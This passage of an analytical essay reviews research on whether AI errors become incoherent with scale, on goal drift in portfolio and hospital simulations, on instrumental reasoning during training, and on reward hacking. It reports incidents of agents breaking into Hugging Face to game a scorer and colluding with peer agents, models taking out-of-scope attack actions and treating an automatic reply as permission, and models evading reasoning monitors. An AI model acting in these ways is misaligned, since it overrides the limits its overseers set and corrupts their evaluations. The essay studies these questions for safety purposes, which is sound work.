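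The same commenter suggests that the result for institutions may come from how people chose them. An institution can become well known by being intelligent or single-minded, but one that is neither will probably remain obscure. A list of famous institutions therefore leaves out most of those low in both qualities, which can make the two look opposed even if they are unrelated.

Even if more intelligent agents are less coherent, they may not be less dangerous. Another commenter rewrote Sohl-Dickstein's argument from the viewpoint of amoebas, which might conclude that humans are too disorganised to threaten them. People routinely kill amoebas with soap and bleach, usually without thinking about it. Sohl-Dickstein says that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently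 has an effectiveness of 50. If a less coherent successor has a capability of 1,000 and applies only a fifth of it, its effectiveness is 200.

### Bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions about coherence with a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error incoherence = variance / error

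Bias is the difference between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how widely its answers spread around their average. Suppose a woman weighs 70 kg. A scale that always shows 72 kg has a squared bias of 4 and no variance, so its error incoherence is 0. Another scale shows 68 kg half the time and 72 kg the other half. It has the same total error, but it is right on average, so its squared bias is 0, its variance is 4, and its error incoherence is 1.

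Error incoherence does not measure how large the error is. If a model has a squared bias of 0.09 and a variance of 0.01, its total error is 0.1 and its error incoherence is 0.1. If a better model has a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0009, its total error is 0.001, a hundred times smaller, but its error incoherence is 0.9. The better model's answers also vary less, and its error incoherence is higher only because its consistent errors have shrunk proportionally more than its random ones.

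### Longer reasoning

Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, so the models are now old. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3, generally with at least 30 attempts at each task. They also trained some small networks of their own. The experiments covered four kinds of task:

- Multiple-choice questions. The models answered questions on graduate-level science (from a collection called GPQA) and general knowledge (from one called MMLU). The commercial models gave a probability for each option, which let them express doubt.
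- Coding. Agents tried to solve 500 reported problems in real software, with up to 250 messages and an hour for each attempt. The researchers recorded which automatic tests the resulting code passed.
- Safety questionnaires. The models answered questions about matters such as being disconnected or having their objectives changed, both by choosing an option and in their own words.
- Imitating an optimiser. Small networks learned to copy a simple program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

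In all four settings, errors were more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more steps. The evidence from the questionnaires is weaker. Hägele and colleagues show multiple-choice results only for the sets of questions with a noticeable trend. Answers in the models' own words had no single correct version, so the researchers could measure only how much they varied. In the most striking example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected. The researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the data.

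Models usually reason for longer about harder questions, so difficulty might explain the result. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question at the median amount of reasoning for that question, and did the same for coding using the number of actions. The errors in the longer attempts were much more incoherent, although those attempts were about as successful as the shorter ones.

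But long reasoning may make more answers plausible. On a chemistry question, for example, a short argument might lead to only one of the options, while a long argument could support any of three. Errors would then vary more across the longer attempts because of the question, not because of anything that happens to a model as it reasons. Comparing attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

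Letting a model think for longer also doesn't necessarily make its errors more erratic. Hägele and colleagues raised the models' reasoning budgets, which control how much they reason. This improved accuracy on the science questions and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. A model that reasons for unusually long when its budget hasn't been raised may be doing so because it has already become confused.

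The study did not test what causes the effect. Hägele and colleagues suggest that variation accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it, but simple accumulation would not be enough to explain the effect. If each of 100 steps adds an independent random error and a small consistent one, the variance is 100 times that of a single step, but the squared bias is 10,000 times as large, because the consistent errors all point the same way. It seems more likely that early mistakes change what the model does later. For example, an agent that misreads a bug report in one attempt may spend the next forty actions repairing the wrong file.

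### Larger models

The effect of size was less clear. Hägele and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters on the general-knowledge questions. They grouped the questions by how long the largest model reasoned about them, treating longer reasoning as a sign of difficulty. Larger models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors were less incoherent than smaller models' on easy questions, but about as incoherent or more so on the hardest, where the trend was noisy. Gemma 3, another family of models, showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3's errors on the hardest general-knowledge questions did not become more incoherent with size.

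Bias fell at a similar rate in all the groups as the models grew, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions. This can raise error incoherence even as a model improves. For example, if each tenfold increase in size divided squared bias by 10 and variance by 3, both would shrink, but variance would make up a larger share of the error.

| Relative size | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Error incoherence |
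|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0123 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 0.0009 | 0.0011 | 0.002 | 0.55 |

Both kinds of failure are far less common in the largest of these models, but most of the remaining error comes from variation between attempts.

The small networks that imitated an optimiser showed the clearest effect of size. Hägele and colleagues started each network from 4,096 points, let it take 2,048 steps and measured how far it ended from the bottom of the bowl. Bias fell much faster than variance as network size increased. Hägele and colleagues conclude that a network learns the correct objective sooner than it learns to pursue it reliably over many steps.

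This experiment measured something slightly different from the others. The researchers switched off random sampling, so a network would follow the same path every time it started from the same point. The variance therefore came from differences between starting points, which shows that the networks' errors depended on where they began.

The forum post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that Hägele and colleagues emphasised the wrong results, because in most of their experiments larger models' errors were as incoherent as smaller models' errors, or less so. Sohl-Dickstein replied that this depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings used to study scale showed a robust increase in incoherence. But those two were the small networks and the 2023 survey, which recorded people's opinions. The third, the only one that measured language models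 of different sizes, gave mixed results.

### What the word "incoherence" suggests

The same post objects that the word "incoherence" suggests much more than the study measured. In ordinary English, an incoherent agent contradicts itself or cannot stick to a plan. A model with high error incoherence may do neither, and may almost always succeed but fail in different ways when it doesn't. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to every question has an error incoherence of zero.

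One of the researchers accepted part of this criticism in the comments below the post and suggested that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had studied. The researcher also acknowledged other kinds of coherence, such as whether a model's mistakes within a single attempt are related. Preference coherence differs from both because it concerns choices rather than mistakes.

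Hägele and colleagues then revised their wording. In an earlier abstract, they had written that models become more incoherent the longer they reason. In the revised version, they used the term "error-incoherence" and wrote that the models' failures become more incoherent. They made similar changes to their blog post, where "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" became "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent". Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the blog post, which he said they had written much more hastily than the paper. The researchers kept their forecast of industrial accidents, but they now call their results "a piece of evidence" for it rather than "evidence".

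### Systematic errors and wrong goals

The new name does not settle whether error incoherence reveals anything about goals. Critics point out that a model can be consistently wrong because it lacks an ability rather than because it has a different goal. A pupil who believes that whales are fish will give the same wrong answer every time without any purpose in doing so. Similarly, the small networks had a high bias because they were too small to copy the optimiser accurately. Their improvement with size is therefore weak evidence about whether larger models are less likely to have a wrong goal.

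Varied behaviour can also serve a single goal. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a skilled opponent is to choose at random, so a perfect player's moves will vary from game to game. Someone who compared those moves with a fixed list of correct ones would find a lot of variance, even though the player was trying to win every time.

Another objection in the critical post is that the study assumes away deceptive schemers, meaning models that hide a goal of their own while pretending to cooperate. Sohl-Dickstein disagreed, arguing that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome its developers did not want, so its failures would appear as bias. This is right if the schemer acts on its goal in most of the attempts researchers measure. But a schemer might behave well whenever it suspected a test, and then neither bias nor variance would reveal its goal.

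A schemer that acted only occasionally could even raise the variance. In the coding experiment, each automatic test is either passed or failed. If an agent's code passes a particular test in a share p of its attempts, then

error = 1 − p

squared bias = (1 − p)²

variance = p(1 − p)

error incoherence = p

Suppose an agent writes perfect code nine times out of ten, but deliberately inserts the same fault in the other attempts, which makes the code fail one test. Its error incoherence is 0.9. An honest agent that failed the same test one time in ten through carelessness would also score 0.9. To tell them apart, researchers would have to check whether the faults in the failed attempts served a common purpose.

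On the other hand, high error incoherence may count slightly against one common account of how superintelligence could go wrong, in which a model becomes good at achieving almost any goal before training has given it the right one. One commenter on the critical post argues that such a model's failures should mostly be consistent, because it would know the best way to achieve its wrong goal and would keep choosing it. If it picked a new goal every day, it would keep undoing its own work. Erratic failures therefore fit better with a model that gets confused. The commenter considers the study evidence for this, though extremely weak.

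Hägele and colleagues make an exception for goals that are misspecified in training. They divide bias into the gap between the model's average behaviour and what training rewarded, and the gap between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. As models become more capable, variance and the first gap may both shrink towards zero, but better learning would not remove the second. If developers reward a coding agent for passing tests, it might just get better at passing them, whether or not its software works.

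Hägele and colleagues believe that the rewarded and intended objectives did not meaningfully differ for the tasks in their study. Their experiments therefore leave out the case in which they would most expect systematic failure. They conclude from this that researchers should worry relatively more about badly chosen training objectives and less about models that coherently pursue goals nobody trained them to have. A superintelligence with a badly chosen training objective could still behave much as Muehlhauser and Helm feared.

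### Trends and thought experiments

The critical post argues that results from small networks provide almost no evidence about superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein replied that current progress in AI rests on extrapolations of this kind. As language models grow, their error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law. Researchers can often predict the error of a large model by fitting this curve to much smaller ones. He expects measured relationships between bias and variance to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do.

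Sohl-Dickstein's opponents reply that their argument never depended on how today's models behave. They think coherence is closely connected with the planning and adapting that long, unfamiliar projects require. One commenter doubts that a data centre full of artificial geniuses could do anything useful unless they could pursue complicated goals over long periods. AI companies are trying to build systems that can. If today's models don't become more coherent as they grow, models with another design or training method might. Sohl-Dickstein answers that companies are working to reduce the total number of errors, not to change the share that comes from variance. He thinks we can't tell from greater success at long tasks what the remaining failures will look like.

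Both sides could be right. A system might complete a year-long project 99% of the time and fail erratically in the remaining 1%. It would be highly coherent in the sense that worries his critics, even though its errors could be highly incoherent by his measure.

Sohl-Dickstein's preference for measurement is reasonable, because we may never get a result that could disprove a thought experiment about a superintelligence. But a scaling law helps with prediction only if the same curve holds across many model sizes, and the effect of size on error incoherence varied with the setting. The effect of longer reasoning was much more consistent, but it is hard to extend to a superintelligence because tasks that are long and difficult for one model may be routine for a better one. If outwitting people were easy for a superintelligence, the results for easy questions would be the most relevant, and on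 those questions the errors of larger models became less incoherent.

Follow-up work has not settled the dispute. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later forum post, adopts the narrower name for the measure and proposes ways to study variance in long tasks that use tools, but reports no new experiments. Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency from run to run in models released as late as mid-2026, but did not divide the models' errors into bias and variance. Hägele and colleagues, however, cite earlier studies in which larger models increasingly made the same mistakes, even when different companies had built them. Purely random errors would not coincide in this way, so at least some of the mistakes that remain in larger models are probably systematic.

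In 2023 Sohl-Dickstein said he would worry more about a superintelligence with a wrong goal if intelligence and coherence began to increase together. The larger Qwen3 models already showed something like this on easy questions, although only in their mistakes on a general-knowledge test.

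## Whether agents keep to a goal, and whether they add goals of their own

A model answering a general-knowledge question has little opportunity to drift from its goal. An agent that works for hours has far more, because each message it reads and each step it takes is added to the text from which it chooses the next step. Omohundro's self-improving machine would protect its goal from such influences, and researchers have tested whether language models do the same. Several incidents in 2026 raised the opposite worry, because agents pursued their tasks so persistently that they attacked computers nobody had asked them to touch.

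### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured it by having four models manage the portfolio of a fictional firm, Apex Capital. They instructed the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and chose stocks that each served only one of the two goals.

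Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails from unhappy stakeholders and news of competitors' success. An agent with the emissions goal might read that pension funds depended on higher returns, for example. No message told it to change its goal, but if it began to give way, it received news articles praising the fund's new direction. The researchers compared its investments with those of an agent under no pressure:

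drift score = share of budget invested in line with the goal, without pressure − the same share under pressure

If the shares are 80% and 60%, the score is 0.2. The maximum is 1, and a negative result counts as zero.

All four models drifted when the instructions merely stated the goal. Drift scores were between 0.51 and 0.93 for agents with the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal, so a preference for profit does not explain the drift. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, the stronger models, drifted furthest from the profit goal, scoring above 0.9, while Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell sharply when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal".

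Some of this drift may have been reasonable. A human fund manager who received a stream of complaints might conclude that the owners had changed their minds. Arike and colleagues found that the most effective messages appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest.

A harder test examined whether a means could turn into an end. The agent first had to make money so that it could reduce emissions later, and it was supposed to notice when the fund had reached a certain size and return to its main goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters, though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold.

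Further experiments suggest that agents such as GPT-4o mini may keep buying high-emission stocks because their record is full of such purchases, rather than because they have come to value profit. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with one long, meaningless message, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the text was not the main cause. They then restored the phase but replaced the agent's own past replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies the record contained, the worse the agents did, and the models that had drifted most in the original test tended to do worst. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

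### Drift from another agent's record

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models and emphatic instructions, running each test ten times. They calculated drift from the agent's current holdings, so an agent could recover fully from an early mistake. Under pressure alone, GPT-4o mini drifted, but the seven newer models showed essentially no drift from the profit goal over 30 quarters.

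The researchers then gave each newer model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue the run for ten more quarters. In a separate test, each model pursued profit for 15 quarters. The researchers then rewrote its original instructions to require lower emissions, without sending a message to announce the change.

| Model | After taking over a drifting record | After a change in its instructions |
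|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| GPT-5-mini | Returned to the goal | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Adopted the new goal |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Continued the drift | Adopted the new goal |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | Usually recognised the goal but pursued it poorly | Usually adopted the new goal |
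| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Drifted to some extent | Kept the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Continued the drift | Kept the old goal |

In both tests, Qwen did what the record showed an agent already doing. In one, it went on seeking profit after its instructions had changed, which on its own looks like the goal protection that Bostrom and Omohundro predict. But it readily gave up the same profit goal when it took over from an agent that had drifted, and a machine that was protecting its goal should have resisted both times.

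Taking over from GPT-4o mini was harder after a task with a temporary goal. When the temporary phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others spent new money correctly but failed to sell the old stocks. Ambiguous instructions may explain part of this behaviour. In the simpler test, after taking over a record that showed drift from the goal, GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the instructions explicitly said that the budget included stocks it already held.

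Menon and colleagues also built a hospital simulation in which the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Messages from the administration and the deaths of patients pushed it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the instruction, and only Qwen drifted notably after taking over from an agent that had given in to this pressure. The researchers suspect that sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio.

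A low drift score is not very comforting here, because critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step and many people would prefer an agent that objected to the instruction. Menon and colleagues point out that agents with less goal drift may also be harder to correct, and that today's agents are less able to carry out a long deception because they drift.

Newer models thus appear to keep to an assigned goal better than older ones, at least against persuasion. This is some evidence against the prediction that more intelligent systems will be less committed to their goals, though the difference may also come from developers training models to follow instructions. Neither study tested whether models have goals that nobody put in the prompt.

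### Instrumental behaviour during reinforcement learning

The instrumental convergence thesis suggests that training a model to pursue goals better might also make it more inclined to avoid shutdown or deceive its overseers. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) looked for this effect in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released checkpoints (saved versions) from different stages of training. The model first learned from example responses, then from comparisons between better and worse responses. In the last stage, reinforcement learning rewarded answers that passed an automatic check, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem.

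The researchers gave 16 checkpoints the same 76 written scenarios, which covered six kinds of behaviour:

- evading shutdown
- hacking computer systems
- making copies of itself
- hiding unwanted behaviour
- appearing aligned for strategic reasons
- deceiving people

In one scenario, the model helps to organise a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt. The researchers asked the model for its plans, including any steps that people might not immediately notice. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how clearly it showed the behaviour in question, and the researchers counted replies that scored at least 0.5. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same replies as a check.

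| Checkpoint | Replies showing the behaviour | 95% confidence interval | Agreement between judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| After example responses | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% | 75.0% |
| After comparisons | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% | 64.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% | 55.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% | 77.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% | 88.2% |

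The rise began before reinforcement learning. The peak is uncertain, because the rate was 34.2% at step 175 and the judges' agreement at step 200 was little better than chance. The fall by the end of training is more convincing. Compared with the earliest checkpoint, the final model stopped showing the behaviour in 13 scenarios and started showing it in three. The average score fell less sharply, from 0.30 to 0.22.

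Replies were limited to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which may have contributed to the fall. Reinforcement learning often makes models reason at greater length. If it did so here, the limit may have cut off some later replies before the model reached a plan, so the judges had less to object to.

Alparslan and colleagues suggest that the reward was too narrow to encourage the behaviour, since a model gains nothing on a mathematics problem by acquiring resources or deceiving anyone. They warn that a reply can show instrumental reasoning even if the model has no corresponding internal goal or tendency to behave that way elsewhere. Likewise, a model that writes less often about pretending to be aligned may have lost the tendency or may only express it less. The scenarios also asked only for text, so the model could not carry out its plans.

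### Reward hacking

An automatic check can encourage a different problem, reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way the designers of the score did not intend. Suppose an honest attempt at a task succeeds with probability h, a cheat would satisfy the basic check with probability c, and a grader notices the cheat and gives it no score with probability d. Reinforcement learning will tend to favour cheating if

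c × (1 − d) > h

If honest attempts succeed 20% of the time and cheats would work 60% of the time if none were caught, the grader has to catch more than two-thirds of the cheats for honesty to earn more reward on average. On an impossible task, honest attempts never succeed, so cheating earns more unless the grader catches every cheat. An agent trained on many such tasks might learn to look for a way around the grader whenever it got stuck.

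Models from more than one company cheat on tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave five models security tasks with clear rules and an intended route to the answer. According to The Decoder, the models used shortcuts or prohibited actions in these shares of their runs:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
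| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

These rates do not show whether training rewarded cheating, because a model could also find a shortcut it was never rewarded for. To find out, researchers would need to know what the graders rewarded during training.

### What the agents sought at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents taking part in one of OpenAI's security evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

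Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of unintended faults in the evaluation. They tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many already had access to an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to also check how they had obtained it.

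The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's search for a way to cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been active in the group for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined. Some took risks that could make them fail their own tasks, to gather information for the others. This may not show devotion to a cause, because some of them believed that they could no longer pass anyway, and other agents used this belief to recruit them.

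One prominent agent hoped Hugging Face's systems were connected to the evaluation. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack, though METR says its run may simply have ended around then. Many agents also wanted to alter the records of their own actions. In every case METR saw, they aimed to fool the scorer rather than people.

These conclusions depend on what the agents wrote. The investigators had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators did not examine how training produced the behaviour, or whether the agents they studied would have done something worse in other circumstances.

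### Out-of-scope actions in government tests

In September 2026, AISI reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software outside the scope of a security test more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

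The attacks could not harm any real system. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that the model proposed an unauthorised attack after receiving a summary of earlier failed attempts, which may have encouraged it to try something more drastic.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope. Astra still occasionally completed an attack. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automatic. According to Punto Informatico, it also justified its actions as harmless or not forbidden. AISI's main caveat is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation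 and changed its behaviour.

An earlier case involved real systems. AISI gave agents internet access for a security exercise and later reviewed 122 runs. It found 19 actions outside the permitted limits, spread over ten runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. So Mythos exceeded the limits in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

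OpenAI says Sol was trying to reach the simulated network and complete its assignment. The prompt named the networks Sol was allowed to attack and several systems it was not, but it did not explain how the agent could use the internet. AISI considers this omission a possible contributing cause. The programmer Simon Willison was not at all surprised that agents with internet access and no cyber classifiers attacked real targets.

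OpenAI's own tests rank Astra and Sol the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the pre-training data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. Both rankings could be accurate if Astra respects clear boundaries but is more willing than Sol to exploit those that seem open to interpretation. AISI's clarified instructions did not stop the attacks completely, which is some evidence against this explanation. Punto Informatico also warns that the usual protections may not be enough for future models, and reports that OpenAI suspended the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra for this reason.

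### Three explanations

An agent that attacks the wrong computer might be pursuing its assigned task too zealously. It might have a habit that earned high scores in training, such as looking for a way round the scorer after a failure. Or it might have a lasting goal of its own that the attack served. Researchers could test these explanations by changing an agent's situation or its training:

| Change | Overzealous pursuit of the task | Habit rewarded in training | Lasting goal of its own |
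|---|---|---|---|
| Make an impossible task solvable | The behaviour mostly stops | It may continue where the situation resembles training | It continues if it still serves the goal |
| Make staying within the limits part of the task | The agent complies | It complies less reliably | It complies when it expects to be caught |
| Give it unrelated tasks | It takes different liberties in each | It repeats similar actions | It works towards the same outcome by different means |
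| Make the behaviour harm the assigned task | It stops | It may carry on regardless | It accepts the harm |
| Penalise the behaviour in training | It becomes more careful if it treats the limits as part of the task | The habit weakens | The goal may survive and the agent may hide it |

The explanations can overlap. Developers who reward agents only for finishing long tasks might train them to be overzealous, and a habit practised on thousands of tasks might become a lasting goal.

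Overzealous pursuit of a goal explains much of the Hugging Face attack, since the agents were trying to pass the evaluation and many had no legitimate way to do so. But it doesn't fully explain why agents kept helping the others after concluding that they could no longer pass themselves. A habit from training would explain this better, especially as agents had been communicating without permission during training since May. METR also noticed that agents worried about the scorer seeing their actions, but not about it seeing their written reasoning. METR suggests they may have learned this in reinforcement learning, because OpenAI tries not to train on that reasoning.

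A lasting goal is the least supported explanation of the attack. The agents gained access to a lot of private data and computing infrastructure, which could have served many goals, but METR describes them using it mainly to learn about the scorer. But an agent with a lasting goal of earning high scores might have done much the same. To detect such a goal, researchers could offer an agent a chance to raise its score on a later task by accepting a lower score on the current one.

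Astra's requests for permission suggest overzealousness rather than a secret aim, since an agent with something to hide would have little reason to announce its plan. Its willingness to accept an automatic reply as approval looks more like a search for an excuse. It might have learned this from graders that penalised agents for failing to ask but did not check whether a person had answered. This is only a guess without the training records. Astra may also have thought that a simulated attack did not matter.

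The internet incident is easier to explain, because Sol was pursuing its assigned objective and the instructions did not make clear whether it could use the internet. SecurityBrief UK reports that AISI likewise attributed out-of-scope behaviour in its testing to an agent persistently pursuing the objective it was given. Mythos's 17 actions might still reflect a habit. Repeating the instructions in a setting without an obvious flag to capture would help show whether they did.

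The drift experiments don't support the lasting-goal explanation either, because agents that appeared to acquire a goal were mostly continuing a pattern in their record. In the OLMo results, instrumental reasoning rose and fell during training, but a habit, a goal or a different reading of the prompt could explain a change in what a model writes.

The lack of evidence for lasting goals is less reassuring because researchers cannot rely on agents' written reasoning. OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade the monitors that read that reasoning, mostly in tests where they were told to try. The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigators to ask whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs, and whether the agent would have gone further in other conditions. The answers would help distinguish a habit from a goal, but finding them would require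 training data that companies rarely share with outsiders.

### Capability or training

Astra completed out-of-scope attacks 4.6 times as often as Sol, but completing an attack depends on skill as well as willingness. If both models attempted an attack in 40% of runs, and Astra succeeded in 73% of its attempts and Sol in 16%, they would complete attacks in about 29% and 6% of runs despite being equally willing.

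The difference in skill is certainly large. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later test in which Astra and a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, while Sol failed every time. AISI had authorised this attack, so the test did not measure whether the models respect limits. Skill probably does not fully explain the September results, because Astra also carried out other unsanctioned activities more often than the older models did. But the completion rates alone cannot show how much more willing it was.

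In tests that counted attempts at cheating, the rate did not clearly rise with capability. Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate of the five models AISI tested, and GPT-5.4 had a higher rate than its two successors. Resistance to drift also varied with model family as much as with general ability. GPT-5-mini recovered from another agent's drift more reliably than Claude Sonnet 4.5, with or without reasoning.

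The OLMo study comes closest to separating capability from training, because it followed one model of a fixed size. The model's rate of instrumental replies fell from 46.1% at the peak to 11.8% at the end, while further training was presumably making it better at mathematics and code. The researchers also tested a version with 32 billion parameters, more than four times as many, at two checkpoints. Its rate also fell, from 35.5% to 22.4%, but was higher than the smaller model's at both checkpoints.

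Whether a model attempts something it shouldn't therefore seems to depend more on its training than on its capability, which better explains how far it gets. The evidence is still thin, because the models from different companies differ in many ways and the OLMo results come from a single family. A better experiment would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, with graders that penalise out-of-scope actions for only one copy. If the copies became equally capable, researchers could attribute any difference in what they attempted to the grading. The researchers would have to test both copies in situations unlike those in training, because the penalised copy might have learned only which actions the graders detect.
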